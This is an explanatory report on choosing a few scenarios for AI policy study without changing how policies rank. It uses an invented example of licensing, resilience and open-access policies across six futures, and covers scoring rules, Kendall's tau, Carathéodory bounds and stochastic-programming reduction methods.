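# Choosing a few AI scenarios for detailed study without changing how policies rank

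## The problem: many futures, few studies, and a ranking to keep

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions when nobody can forecast events well enough to plan around a single prediction. Planners describe several possible futures and ask how each available policy would fare in each one. The oil company Shell did much to make the practice known. One scenario from its work in the late 1960s described a very rapid rise in the price of oil. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019) recount in *Supporting DMDU* that people believed thinking through this scenario gave Shell an advantage in the 1973 oil crisis.

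Scenario reduction replaces a large set of futures with a small one. A future is one possible course of events, which an analyst describes by giving a value to each uncertain factor, such as how fast AI capabilities grow or how often people misuse openly released models. Just six factors with three possible values each yield 729 combinations. A scenario is a future chosen and written up for study, though much of the technical literature uses "scenario" for both. A government that compares its policies across a handful of scenarios may rank the policies differently than it would across the full set of futures.

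### Why analysts cut large sets down

The number of futures in a study depends largely on their purpose. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) found two approaches in the literature on planning water systems. Researchers who want coherent stories about alternative worlds usually work with about 3 to 9 futures, often written with stakeholders. Researchers who want to cover a broad range of combined changes generate about 100 to 15,000 by computer, with little outside input.

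Analysts who start with thousands of scenarios often end up needing only a few. Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, give three reasons: the people who use the results can examine only a small number closely, evaluating policies in each scenario takes computing power, and analysts can develop each scenario further when they have fewer to work on.

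When people rather than a simulation supply the scores, attention is the tightest of these limits. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US-based experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study of laws and policies that might prevent AI catastrophes. They used a Delphi exercise, a structured survey that typically runs over several rounds and lets participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. If a similar panel had to judge three policies in each of 100 futures, each member would have to make 300 judgements and could give most of the futures only a minute or two. With six futures, each member would have to make only 18 judgements.

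Studying fewer futures saves effort, but it can change how policies rank. McPhail and colleagues describe an airport-planning experiment in which researchers compared a static plan with an adaptive one, which changes as demand develops. The static plan did better across a narrow range of future demand, but the adaptive plan did better across a wide range. Rankings don't always reverse like this. In McPhail and colleagues' own test, on a model of a polluted lake, most rankings barely moved. But an analyst who has studied only a few futures can't tell whether the ranking would change if he studied more.

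### Two traditions of scenario reduction

The older techniques come from stochastic programming, a branch of operations research that looks for the best decision when some of the data are random. A typical problem has two stages. An electricity company must decide today which power plants to have running tomorrow, and tomorrow, once it knows the demand, it adjusts their output at some further cost. The company wants to minimise the cost of today's decision plus the average cost of tomorrow's adjustments, weighted by each future's probability. Including more futures makes the average more accurate but the problem slower to solve. *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (Werner, Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports that when some decisions must be whole numbers, such as switching a plant on or off, the solution time grows exponentially with the number of futures.

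*Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, 2003) gave the task its classical form, which is to fix the number of futures to keep, then find the subset of that size, and the probabilities on it, that are closest to the original distribution. This method is distribution-driven because it compares futures with one another and ignores the decision. Later researchers came to see that as its weakness, and since about 2009 some of them have proposed problem-driven methods, which judge a future by how it affects the decision, for instance by how much a company would lose if it prepared for one future and met another.

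Analysts judge both kinds of method by the same test. They find the best decision for the reduced set, apply it to the full set, and measure how much worse it does there than the best decision for the full set. This tests only the top choice, which is enough for an electricity company choosing a schedule. A government often needs to know how the other options rank too, because its first choice may fail in parliament or cost too much.

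The other tradition, planning under deep uncertainty, deals with situations where there is no agreed distribution for a reduced set to stay close to. Uncertainty is deep when decision-makers don't know, or disagree about, how the system behaves, how probable its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. Researchers in this field use a computer model to generate what-if cases. Each run shows what would follow if a particular set of assumptions were true, and is not a prediction. Kwakkel and Haasnoot defend relying on models by citing evidence that people reason poorly about complex systems unaided, overlooking feedback, delays and nonlinear effects. Analysts test each policy across a large set of runs and look for one that is robust, meaning that its performance depends only weakly on which future occurs.

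Writers in this second tradition are also wary of rankings. Kwakkel and Haasnoot would rather analysts help the parties deliberate over trade-offs than announce the right choice. That seems sensible as advice on how to run a process, but deliberation has to end in a decision. A minister with one budget must fund some proposals ahead of others, so the order matters whether or not a report states it.

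AI policy looks more like the second case than the first, since informed people disagree widely about how likely we are to lose control of AI. But the mathematics of the first tradition works just as well if nobody believes the probabilities and the numbers are treated only as weights. Each weight is the share a future counts for when an analyst averages the scores.

### Three policies in six futures

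In a small example, a government is considering three policies. Under L, it licenses the training of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Under R, it spends on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Under O, it supports open access to AI models. Such policies have advocates. Jackson (2026), for example, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core elements of national AI strategy.

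The table below shows each policy's score in six futures, where higher is better. All the numbers are invented, so they are not evidence for or against licensing or anything else.

| Policy | F1: slow progress, little misuse | F2: slow progress, open models misused | F3: steady progress, society adapts | F4: steady progress, power concentrated | F5: fast progress, AI controlled | F6: fast progress, control lost |
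|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (licensing) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| R (resilience) | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| O (open access) | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

No policy scores best in every future. Open access scores best in F1 and F3, where little goes wrong. Resilience scores best in F2, and licensing in the other three. To rank the policies, the government therefore needs a scoring rule, also called a robustness metric, that turns each policy's row of scores into one number. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), divide these rules into three steps. The analyst transforms the scores or leaves them unchanged, chooses which futures to count, and then combines the scores from those futures.

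The mean rule averages a policy's unchanged scores over every future. If policy p scores s(p, f) in future f, its value is the sum of s(p, f) over all n futures, divided by n. The equal-weight version is usually called Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which holds that someone with no reason to think one future more likely than another should treat them alike. In the example, licensing has a mean of 33/6 = 5.5, resilience 30/6 = 5.0 and open access 29/6 ≈ 4.83.

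The worst-case rule, which goes back to Abraham Wald's 1950 work, ranks policies by their lowest scores. Licensing gets 3, from F1. Resilience gets 1 and open access 0, both from F6. The order is again L, R, O.

Leonard Savage's 1951 regret rule first converts each score into a regret, which is the best score any policy in the table achieves in that future minus the policy's own score: r(p, f) = max over q of s(q, f), minus s(p, f). In F1, open access has the best score, 8, so licensing, which scores 3, has a regret of 5. The rule then ranks the policies by their largest regret, from smallest to largest.

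| Regret | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| O | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

So all three rules produce the order L, R, O in this example, though on real problems such rules often give different orders. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares criteria of this sort by the axioms they satisfy. Regret also depends on which policies are in the table. If the government dropped open access from consideration, the best score would fall from 8 to 5 in F1 and from 9 to 6 in F3, and licensing's largest regret would shrink from 5 to 3 although nothing about licensing had changed. Comparing regrets between a full and a reduced set of futures therefore requires keeping the list of policies fixed.

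### Measuring whether the order survives

A reduced set of scenarios preserves rank if it puts the policies in the same order as the full set does under the same scoring rule. The scores may change. If every policy's mean score rose by two points, the ranking and any decision based on it would stay the same.

Preservation is all or nothing, so analysts also want a measure of how far two rankings agree. The usual one is Kendall's tau, after the statistician Maurice Kendall, who introduced it in 1938. It works on pairs. Take any two policies and ask whether both rankings have the same one ahead. If so the pair is concordant, and if the rankings disagree it is discordant. With m policies there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and

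tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (m(m − 1)/2).

Identical rankings give +1 and reversed ones −1. Ties need an adjustment, for which McPhail and colleagues use a variant called tau-b.

Three policies make three pairs, so without ties tau can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1. Tau also gives every pair equal weight. Swapping the top two policies lowers it to 1/3, and so does swapping the bottom two, but only the first swap changes which policy a government would choose if it could adopt just one. Tau is therefore best read alongside a statement of which policy came first.

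### Keeping two futures of the six

Suppose the government can study only two futures in depth. A natural choice is one mild future and one grave one, F1 and F6. A team that thinks rapid progress is far-fetched might prefer F1 and F3. The table gives the results for L, R and O, in that order, with the futures in each set weighted equally.

| Futures kept | Means | Worst cases | Largest regrets | Tau of the mean ranking against the full set |
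|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 5.5, 5.0, 4.83 | 3, 1, 0 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| F1 and F6 | 5, 3, 4 | 3, 1, 0 | 5, 6, 7 | 1/3 |
| F1 and F3 | 3.5, 5.5, 8.5 | 3, 5, 8 | 5, 3, 0 | −1 |

Each policy has the same worst case and largest regret across F1 and F6 as it does across all six futures. This is because each rule uses only one future per policy, and that future is always F1 or F6. Licensing has its lowest score and largest regret in F1, and the other two policies have theirs in F6.

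The ranking changes under the mean, which uses every future. Licensing stays first, but open access overtakes resilience, which leaves two concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so tau falls to (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. From F1 to F6, resilience's score minus open access's is −3, +5, −3, +1, 0 and +1, a total of +1. Resilience's lead depends on F2, the future in which people misuse open models, and F2 was dropped from the set. The lead was small even across the full set, where one more point for open access in any future would have tied the two.

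This reduction does no harm by the standard of stochastic programming. Licensing is the best policy for F1 and F6 and also for the full set, so the loss is zero. But the reduction would change the choice of a government that can't get a licensing law passed, because the best remaining policy is open access in the two-future study and resilience in the six-future study.

F1 and F3 do much worse, completely reversing the mean, worst-case and regret rankings. A government that relied on this pair would choose open access, whose average score across the six futures is 0.67 points, or about 12%, lower than that of licensing. The two futures tell different stories, one slow and quiet, the other steady and well managed, but they affect the comparison in almost the same way. In both, open access scores three points higher than resilience and five higher than licensing, so keeping both futures adds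 little to keeping just one.

Most ways of keeping two of the six futures change the ranking, so these failures can't be put down to perverse choices. Under the mean rule with equal weights, only four of the fifteen possible pairs of futures preserve the order: F2 with F6, and any two of F4, F5 and F6. Another, F2 with F5, ties licensing with resilience at the top. The other ten reverse at least one pair of policies.

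A reduced set can only preserve the ranking from a particular list of futures, and that ranking can depend on where the analysts decided one future ends and the next begins. This is an old objection to equal weighting. If the analysts had split F1 into two futures, one with a recession and one without, and given both the same scores as F1, the means over seven futures would have been 5.14 for licensing, 5.0 for resilience and 5.29 for open access, and open access would have ranked first. Duplicates like these don't affect the worst-case and regret rules, but splitting a future into parts with different scores can. If licensing scored 0 in one half of F1 and 6 in the other, its average over the two would still be 3, but its worst case would drop to 0 and resilience would lead under the worst-case rule.

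## When a smaller set can keep the ranking

A reduced set of futures can keep the policy that ranks first, the whole order of the policies, or the gaps between their scores. A government needs only the top policy if it will adopt just one and expects no obstacles. It needs the whole order if its first choice may fail, and the gaps if the policies differ in cost, since a lead of three points would justify an expensive new licensing agency but a lead of half a point may not. A set that keeps every gap also keeps the order, and one that keeps the order also keeps the top policy, but the reverse is not true in either case.

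In the example of licensing (L), resilience (R) and open access (O), a single future is enough to keep the order under the mean rule. Licensing scores 6 in F4, resilience 5 and open access 4. But the gaps between successive policies are both 1 in F4, while the gaps between their mean scores across all six futures are 0.5 and 0.17. A government that studied only F4 would think that falling back from resilience to open access loses as much as falling back from licensing to resilience, when it loses a third as much. It would also learn nothing about misuse or loss of control. Matching the order is a weak test because three policies have only six possible orders (leaving ties aside), so a badly chosen future has a fair chance of matching by luck.

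Researchers who evaluate machine learning models face a similar problem, with models in place of policies and test datasets in place of futures, because running every model on every dataset takes a lot of computation. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) compared several ways of choosing a few datasets. On a benchmark of 57 language tasks and 31 models, choosing tasks that differed as much as possible kept the overall order better than random choice did. Averaged over subsets of 2 to 20 tasks, the Spearman correlation with the full ranking, which runs from −1 to +1 like Kendall's tau, was about 0.96, against 0.93 for random choice. But the same method was worse at keeping the best model first. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the best model stays first and falls as that model ranks lower, averaged 0.44, against 0.64 for random choice.

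### How much error a ranking can absorb

Suppose every policy's value on the reduced set is within e of its value on the full set. If policy A leads policy B by g on the full set, then at worst A's value falls by e and B's rises by e, so A's lead on the reduced set is at least g − 2e. So any two policies more than 2e apart on the full set keep their order, whatever the scoring rule.

In the example, the smallest gap between mean scores is 0.17, so an error below 0.083 guarantees the whole order. An error below 0.25 is enough to guarantee that licensing stays first. A panel of experts scoring from 0 to 10 is unlikely to be accurate to 0.083, so a study of these three policies should probably report resilience and open access as tied.

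The condition is sufficient but not necessary. F4 alone changes open access's value by 0.83 and still keeps the order. Two policies can switch places only if an error changes the gap between their scores. Errors that all the policies share cancel out, so choosing two grim futures doesn't affect the ranking if every policy's score falls by the same amount.

Under the worst-case rule, dropping futures can raise a policy's lowest score but can't reduce it. So if no policy's lowest score rises by more than e, any two policies whose lowest scores differ by more than e keep their order. The same holds for maximum regret, which dropping futures can lower but not raise.

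Evaluations of AI models illustrate the gap condition. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's scores on many benchmarks from its results on a few. The predictions put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. Models next to each other on a leaderboard often have scores so close that a small prediction error reverses their order. High overall agreement can also include many reversed pairs. According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), a Kendall's tau of t means that a share (1 − t)/2 of the pairs are in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.8 leaves one pair in ten reversed.

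### Few futures suffice when the scores are known

F1 and F6 are enough to rank the policies in the example under the worst-case and regret rules, because each rule takes a policy's value from a single future. Ranking m policies under either rule therefore requires at most m futures, provided the list of policies stays the same.

For the mean, m futures are also enough, even though the mean depends on every future. With three policies, each future has two relevant gaps, licensing's lead over resilience and its lead over open access. These are −2 and −5 in F1, and 6 and 7 in F6. If each future is plotted as a point with its two gaps as coordinates, the gaps across the full set are the average of the six points, which lies inside the polygon they span. Any point inside a polygon lies inside, or on the edge of, a triangle whose corners are corners of the polygon, so three futures with suitable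 weights reproduce both average gaps exactly.

Carathéodory's theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points, and in general no smaller number is enough (Barman 2014, *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs*). With m policies there are m − 1 independent gaps, so at most m futures are needed, however many the full set contains.

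The proof is also a recipe. Start with the weights of the full set. While more than m futures carry weight, there are more weights to adjust than conditions to meet, since the conditions are only the m − 1 gaps and the requirement that the weights sum to one. Some shift of weight among the futures therefore leaves every gap unchanged. Push that shift until one future's weight reaches zero, drop that future, and repeat. One result for the example is this:

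| | F1 | F2 | F6 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.434 | 0.225 | 0.341 | 1 |
| L minus R | −2 | −3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| R minus O | −3 | 5 | 1 | 0.17 |

The policies' weighted scores are 4.81, 4.31 and 4.15. Each is 0.69 below its value on the full set, so the gaps between policies are the same. An analyst who also wants to match the full-set scores needs at most one more future.

The weight on F1 also covers the dropped futures that F1 stands in for, so it isn't an estimate of how likely F1 itself is. Choosing the weights matters as much as choosing the futures. With equal weights, F1 and F4 give scores of 4.5, 5 and 6, which reverses the ranking. With weights of 1/6 and 5/6, the same two futures give 5.5, 5.0 and 4.67, almost exactly the full-set means. Presenting a few scenarios side by side and letting readers weigh them equally is therefore a choice that can decide the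 ranking.

Weights that work for one scoring rule may not work for another. Perny and Spanjaard (2012), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios*, give the example of an ambulance driver with eleven possible routes and two possible states of the traffic. One route has the lowest worst-case travel time, 9 in both states, but no choice of weights gives it the lowest weighted average. An analyst who wants to use several rules can keep the futures each one needs. In this report's example, F1, F2 and F6 happen to be enough for all three rules because they include the two futures that determine the worst cases and the regrets.

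All these constructions require the full table of scores, and an analyst who has that table already knows the ranking. They are useful when rough scores for every future are easy to produce and careful ones take much more work. Suppose an analyst picks futures and weights that reproduce the gaps in a rough table, and each rough score is within δ of what careful study would find. The full-set gap and the reduced-set gap can then each differ from the rough gap by up to 2δ, so they lie within 4δ of each other, and any pair of policies more than 4δ apart keeps its order. If the rough scores are accurate to within half a point, this guarantee covers pairs more than two points apart, but no pair in the example is that far apart.

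### Why random choice struggles with close policies

An analyst with no scores at all could draw futures at random. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits how often this goes wrong. If scores run from 0 to 10, the difference between two policies in any one future lies between −10 and 10. When the true gap is g and the analyst draws k futures independently, the chance that the sample fails to put the better policy ahead is at most exp(−kg²/200). Setting that to 5% gives

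k = 200 ln(20)/g² ≈ 599/g².

A gap of 3 needs about 67 draws. A gap of 0.5, like the one between licensing and resilience, needs about 2,400, and the gap of 0.17 between resilience and open access needs more than 21,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number of draws needed. Adding policies increases it much less. Ranking ten policies correctly at the same confidence, with neighbours equally far apart, takes about 1.7 times as many draws as ranking a single pair.

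These worst-case figures allow for each policy to beat the other by ten points in many futures, but real differences are usually smaller. Licensing's lead over resilience ranges only from −3 to 6, and a normal approximation based on the actual spread gives a requirement of about 110 draws. Drawing each future at most once also reduces the number of draws needed when the set is small. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) uses a bound for this case that Robert Serfling published in 1974. By that bound, an analyst with 729 futures needs 560 of them to rank two policies with a gap of 0.5, fewer than 2,400 but still most of the set.

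Random choice does much better when a moderate error is acceptable. *Approximate Carathéodory bounds via Discrepancy Theory* (Reis and Rothvoss, 2022) describes a result for tables with n rows, n columns and entries between −1 and 1. For any weighting of the columns, some equally weighted average of about log(n)/ε² columns comes within ε of the weighted average in every row. One way to prove such results is to draw columns at random and show that the draw succeeds with positive probability. Reis and Rothvoss also show that deliberate selection can beat independent random draws. For a fixed number of policies (rows), the results they collect imply that the error of the best choice of k futures (columns) shrinks in proportion to 1/k, while the error of a random choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. But finding the best choice again requires the scores.

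An analyst who doesn't know how every policy scores in every future can choose futures by their descriptions. Gusev and Zaytsev tested a similar approach, selecting datasets by their features and not by how models performed on them. In time series classification, with 112 datasets and 35 methods, the best strategy reached a Spearman correlation of 0.95 using five datasets. In recommender systems, with 30 datasets and 9 models, no strategy beat random choice on that measure. Gusev and Zaytsev conclude that the available descriptions of the recommender datasets carried little information about how models would rank on them. A planner who picks scenarios for their variety relies on the same assumption, that policies perform similarly in futures with similar descriptions.

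### Limits on choosing by resemblance

The distribution-driven methods of stochastic programming rest on the same assumption, and mathematicians have worked out how much error the reduction can introduce. They often measure the difference between two sets of futures by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest version is the smallest total of weight times distance needed to move the full set's weights onto the reduced set. If a policy's score changes by at most K points per unit of distance, its mean score changes by at most K times the Wasserstein distance. That product can serve as the e in the error condition.

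Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues (2017), in *Scenario Reduction Revisited*, asked how large the distance can get even when the analyst chooses as well as possible. For n equally weighted futures inside a ball of radius 1, reduced to k points that the analyst may place anywhere, they proved that it never exceeds

√((n − k)/(n − 1)).

For 100 futures and 10 points, this is 0.95, hardly better than the limit of 1 for a single point. If scores can change by 5 per unit of distance, the error condition then protects only pairs whose scores differ by more than 9.5, which is almost no protection on a scale from 0 to 10.

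Ordinary sets of points can come close to the worst-case bound. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues found that for 100 randomly sampled points, the actual distance approached the bound as the number of dimensions rose from 25 to 100. When there are many dimensions, random points all lie about equally far from one another, so none of them represents the rest well. AI futures described by dozens of independent factors would behave the same way.

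Requiring the kept points to be futures from the original set increases the reduced set's distance from the original by a factor of at most √2 or 2, depending on which version of the distance is used. The best reduced set is also hard to compute. The standard greedy method, which many power-system analysts use, can choose a set that is farther from the original than the best one by an arbitrarily large factor. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues offer what they believe is the first fast algorithm with a proven limit on that factor.

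This is consistent with Carathéodory's theorem, because the Wasserstein bound concerns how much futures differ in their descriptions, which may have dozens of dimensions, while a comparison of three policies has only two, however many factors the futures have. Strong guarantees therefore tend to come from the structure of a particular decision. Schindler (2020), in *Scalable Stochastic Optimization*, proved that a company with linked hydropower plants can plan its daily bids in two energy markets using far fewer scenarios without making the decision worse. For the control of linear systems, *Scenario Reduction with Guarantees for Stochastic Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (2024) groups scenarios by a measure of error directly linked to the cost of the decision. *Optimal Scenario Reduction for One- and Two-Stage Robust Optimization* (2022) bounds the loss when an analyst replaces a whole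 set of cost scenarios with one and judges decisions by their worst case. All three guarantees cover the chosen decision or its cost, but not which policy ranks second.

### Policies that arrive later

A reduced set that works perfectly for the policies in the table can fail when a new policy is added. Suppose someone proposes N, an international treaty on training frontier models, which is burdensome in quiet futures and very valuable when power is concentrated or progress is fast. It scores 2, 2, 2, 10, 10 and 8 in F1 to F6. Its mean over the full set is 5.67, which puts it first. In the weighted set of F1, F2 and F6, which reproduced the gaps among the other three policies exactly, it scores 4.04 and comes last.

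The treaty does best in F4 and F5, and neither future is in the reduced set. Dropping them did not change the ranking of licensing, resilience and open access, because other futures could be weighted to have the same combined effect on the gaps among those three. No weighting of those futures does the same for the gaps between the treaty and the other policies. The cruder pair of F1 and F4, weighted 1/6 and 5/6, puts the treaty first only by luck, and it overstates the treaty's lead over licensing as 3.17 instead of 0.17.

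The reduced set will correctly rank a new package that scores halfway between licensing and resilience in every future, because the package's average score will also be halfway between theirs. If a new policy stays within δ of some blend of the old ones in every future, the reduced set misjudges its gap to them by at most 2δ. So a set chosen using these three policies can probably rank a softer version of licensing, but it is least reliable for a new kind of policy.

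Something similar happens when researchers predict AI models' scores from a small part of a benchmark. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that all of them relied on new models resembling the old ones. Accuracy fell markedly on models stronger than those the methods had learned from, and evaluators most want to test these stronger models. One method, adapted from a statistical technique for correcting biased samples, consistently beat the plain average of a random sample, even on stronger models, but only modestly.

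Adding a policy can also change the order of the existing ones under the regret rule. A subsidy, X, that scores 10 in F1 and 1 in every other future would have the lowest mean and the largest regret in the table, so nobody would choose it. But it would raise the best available score in F1 from 8 to 10, which would increase licensing's regret there from 5 to 7. Resilience's largest regret comes from F6 and would stay at 6, so resilience would take first place.

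| Largest regret | L | R | O | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six futures, without X | 5 | 6 | 7 | – |
| Six futures, with X | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| F1 and F6 only, with X | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

F1 and F6 are no longer enough to keep the ranking. With only those two futures, the subsidy ties with resilience for first place, because F3, where the subsidy does worst by comparison, is missing. Under the mean and worst-case rules, adding a policy can't reorder the existing ones, since each policy's value depends only on its own scores.

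### Savage's small worlds

These conditions all take the full set of futures as given, but each future in it is already a simplification. "Fast progress, control lost", for example, covers many more detailed courses of events. Leonard Savage, who proposed the regret rule, met this problem in his theory of rational choice. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that a state of the world, in this theory, is a description detailed enough to determine the consequence of every available act. Real people use a coarser set of states, which Savage called a small world. The small-worlds problem is to say when a person would make the same decision with coarse states as with finer ones.

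Under the mean rule, the two decisions agree if each policy's score in a coarse future is the weighted average of its scores in the finer futures inside it, with the same weights for every policy, and the coarse future's weight is the sum of theirs. Experts who score a coarse future by picturing one vivid case will break this condition. Suppose resilience got its 1 in F6 because the panel imagined a total loss of control, but half of F6 consists of partial losses in which resilience would score 9. Its score in F6 should then be 5, which raises its mean from 5.0 to 5.67 and puts it ahead of licensing. The worst-case rule is even more fragile, because a single bad case inside a coarse future can determine a policy's value.

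According to *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), Savage replied by appealing to an ideal in which whatever a decision-maker leaves out of the model is already implicit in his judgements, so spelling it out could not change his choice. This requires judgements that take everything into account, which a panel with a minute per future can't make. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) reports that Savage himself called the assumption of an exhaustive list of states "preposterous".

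In contrast, *Defeasible Decisions* accepts that more detail can change the choice and proposes that people enlarge their models over time. A critic could object that their early and late decisions may conflict, leaving them open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The reply is that the conflict is only hypothetical, because nobody who has committed to the first act would also take the second. This seems right for governments, which can revise a ranking before they legislate but not easily afterwards.

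The economics paper *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a person with limited memory who is trying to learn which of several possible states is the true one. Ignoring some states is never optimal when there are few relative to his memory, but when there are many, it can be optimal to ignore some and concentrate on the rest. That is a reason to study a few futures well, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking matches the one he would have reached with a better memory.

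Models of unawareness, also part of this literature, focus on the states the decision-maker has in mind, so in these models it matters less whether the list of states covers the whole world. It still matters for a government, which faces the consequences if a state missing from its list occurs.

The only one of these replies an analyst can act on is enlarging the model, which means splitting a future into finer ones and scoring the policies again. In the example, which has six equally weighted futures, a split puts resilience ahead of licensing only if it changes the difference between their scores in the split future by more than 3 points.

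## Selection by statistical closeness

Distribution-driven methods choose futures by their descriptions, so an analyst can use them before anyone has scored a policy. The methods require a weight for each future and a distance that measures how much two futures differ.

Suppose analysts rate the six futures in the licensing example from 0 to 10 on two factors, how fast AI progresses and how openly developers release their models. These ratings are invented too.

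| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Openness | 7 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A simple distance adds the difference in speed to the difference in openness. F1 and F2 are then 1 + 3 = 4 apart. The closest pair is F5 and F6, which are 1 apart, and the farthest is F2 and F6, which are 13 apart.

### Moving weight to the nearest survivor

The Wasserstein distance is a transport distance. It measures the least movement needed to shift all the weight onto the futures that remain, counting both how much weight moves and how far.

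Dupačová and colleagues proved that once the analyst has decided which futures to keep, the cheapest way is to send each dropped future's entire weight to its nearest survivor. If p(i) is the weight of future i and c(i, j) is the distance between futures i and j, the cost is

sum over dropped futures i of p(i) × (smallest c(i, j) over kept futures j).

The analyst adds each dropped future's weight to that of the nearest kept future. If the analyst drops only F6, its weight of 1/6 moves a distance of 1 to F5, and weight times distance is about 0.17.

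The hard part is deciding which futures to keep, because there are about 10²² ways to choose 10 from 729. According to Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues, standard optimisation software can find the best subset when there are up to roughly a thousand futures, but most analysts use a shortcut for larger problems.

Forward selection adds one future at a time, choosing whichever reduces the transport cost most. In the example it begins with F3, the most central future, which gives a transport cost of 4.67. Adding F5 lowers this to 2.17, and adding F2 lowers it to 1.33. F4 and F1 come next, and F6 comes last because representing it by F5 adds so little to the transport cost. The procedure never revisits a choice, so it can miss the best set. F1 and F5 together have a transport cost of 2.00, lower than that of F3 and F5, but the procedure had already chosen F3.

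Backward reduction instead starts with every future and repeatedly deletes the one whose removal changes the distribution least, adding its weight to the nearest remaining future. Here it deletes F5 or F6 first. Deleting either changes the distribution by the same amount, because they have equal weights and each is the other's nearest neighbour.

### What 90% accuracy meant

Dupačová and colleagues tested both procedures on hour-by-hour forecasts of one week's electricity demand for a real system of 25 thermal and 7 pumped-storage hydro units. They treated the first day's demand as known and let demand on each of the other six days be low, medium or high, which gives 3⁶ = 729 equally weighted futures.

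They reported that a reduced set with half of the futures kept about 90% relative accuracy. Accuracy counts as zero when the analyst keeps only the best single future, so 90% means that the transport distance from the reduced set to the full set is a tenth of the distance from that single future to the full set. It doesn't mean that a schedule based on the reduced set would cost within 10% of the best one, or that nine out of ten comparisons between schedules would give the same result.

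Small sets did worse on this measure. With ten futures, forward selection left 48% of the reference distance, and with five it left 58%. Forward selection usually produced slightly closer sets than backward reduction, but it was much slower for large sets. On the computers of the time, it took more than two hours to pick 600 futures, while backward reduction took eight seconds. For sets of 50 or fewer, forward selection was fast enough to be the better choice.

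### Testing the schedules themselves

Werner, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Reduction for the Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problem*, measured the quality of the decision instead. The decision was which of 32 generators to run the next day in a power network with six wind farms. They drew 200 wind scenarios from a forecast, reduced the set, and used the reduced set to choose a schedule. They then applied the usual test, measuring how much more this schedule cost than the best one across all 200 scenarios. They repeated this for 11 draws of 200 scenarios.

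The comparison used forward selection with all five distances, so differences in the results can't come from the selection procedure. One distance compared scenarios by their wind output alone, and the other four, the decision-based distances, also used information about the scheduling problem. With 25 or more scenarios, all five distances led to good schedules in most draws. With a single scenario, four of the five, including the one based on wind output, gave poor schedules whose quality varied widely from draw to draw. The best decision-based distance had an error of around 2% with five scenarios.

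The 2026 follow-up by Werner and colleagues used 50 draws on the small network and 10 draws of 1,000 scenarios on a much larger one. Commonly used distances often needed 25 scenarios or more to do as well as the best distance did with about five. So closeness of inputs works for this problem, given enough scenarios. A computer can easily handle 25, but a panel of experts would struggle to study that many in depth.

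### What happens to extreme futures

Dropping a future with a small weight carries a small penalty, even if that future is unlike all the others. The penalty for dropping a future with a weight of 1% that lies 20 units from the nearest one kept is 0.2, the same as for dropping one with a weight of 20% that lies 1 unit away.

Koo, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of scenario reduction approaches for reservoir inflow timeseries*, studied this for floods at the Daecheong reservoir in South Korea. A neural network generated 1,000 possible series of inflows for the next 12 hours, at each of six moments during two past floods. The researchers reduced these to between 10 and 50 series using four distances. For two of them, the Wasserstein distance and the energy distance, they used forward selection. (The energy distance compares how far apart futures are between the two sets with how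 far apart they are within each set.)

For the other two distances, they used clustering, which sorts futures into groups with similar descriptions and keeps one from each group. They paired Euclidean (straight-line) distance with k-means clustering, which builds groups around averages, and Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences hour by hour, with k-medians, which builds groups around medians. An average of several inflow series may not be a plausible flood, so the researchers kept the real series nearest to each group's centre. The same precaution makes sense for AI futures, because averaging a future in which people keep control with one in which they lose it doesn't produce a coherent course of events.

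The energy distance best preserved the averages, the spread and the correlations between hours, but both it and the Wasserstein distance tended to leave out rare extremes. In one of the six cases, with ten series kept, the gap in total inflow between the largest and smallest series was about 2,500 units under the two clustering methods and less than 1,500 under the two distance methods. All four methods captured the extremes adequately once they kept 30 series or more.

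For a reservoir manager, the extremes matter most. During the 2012 flood, inflow peaked at 3,093 cubic metres per second. The average of the generated series peaked at 2,354, while the highest series reached 3,065. A set that matched the average perfectly but left out the top of the range would have included nothing close to the flood that occurred.

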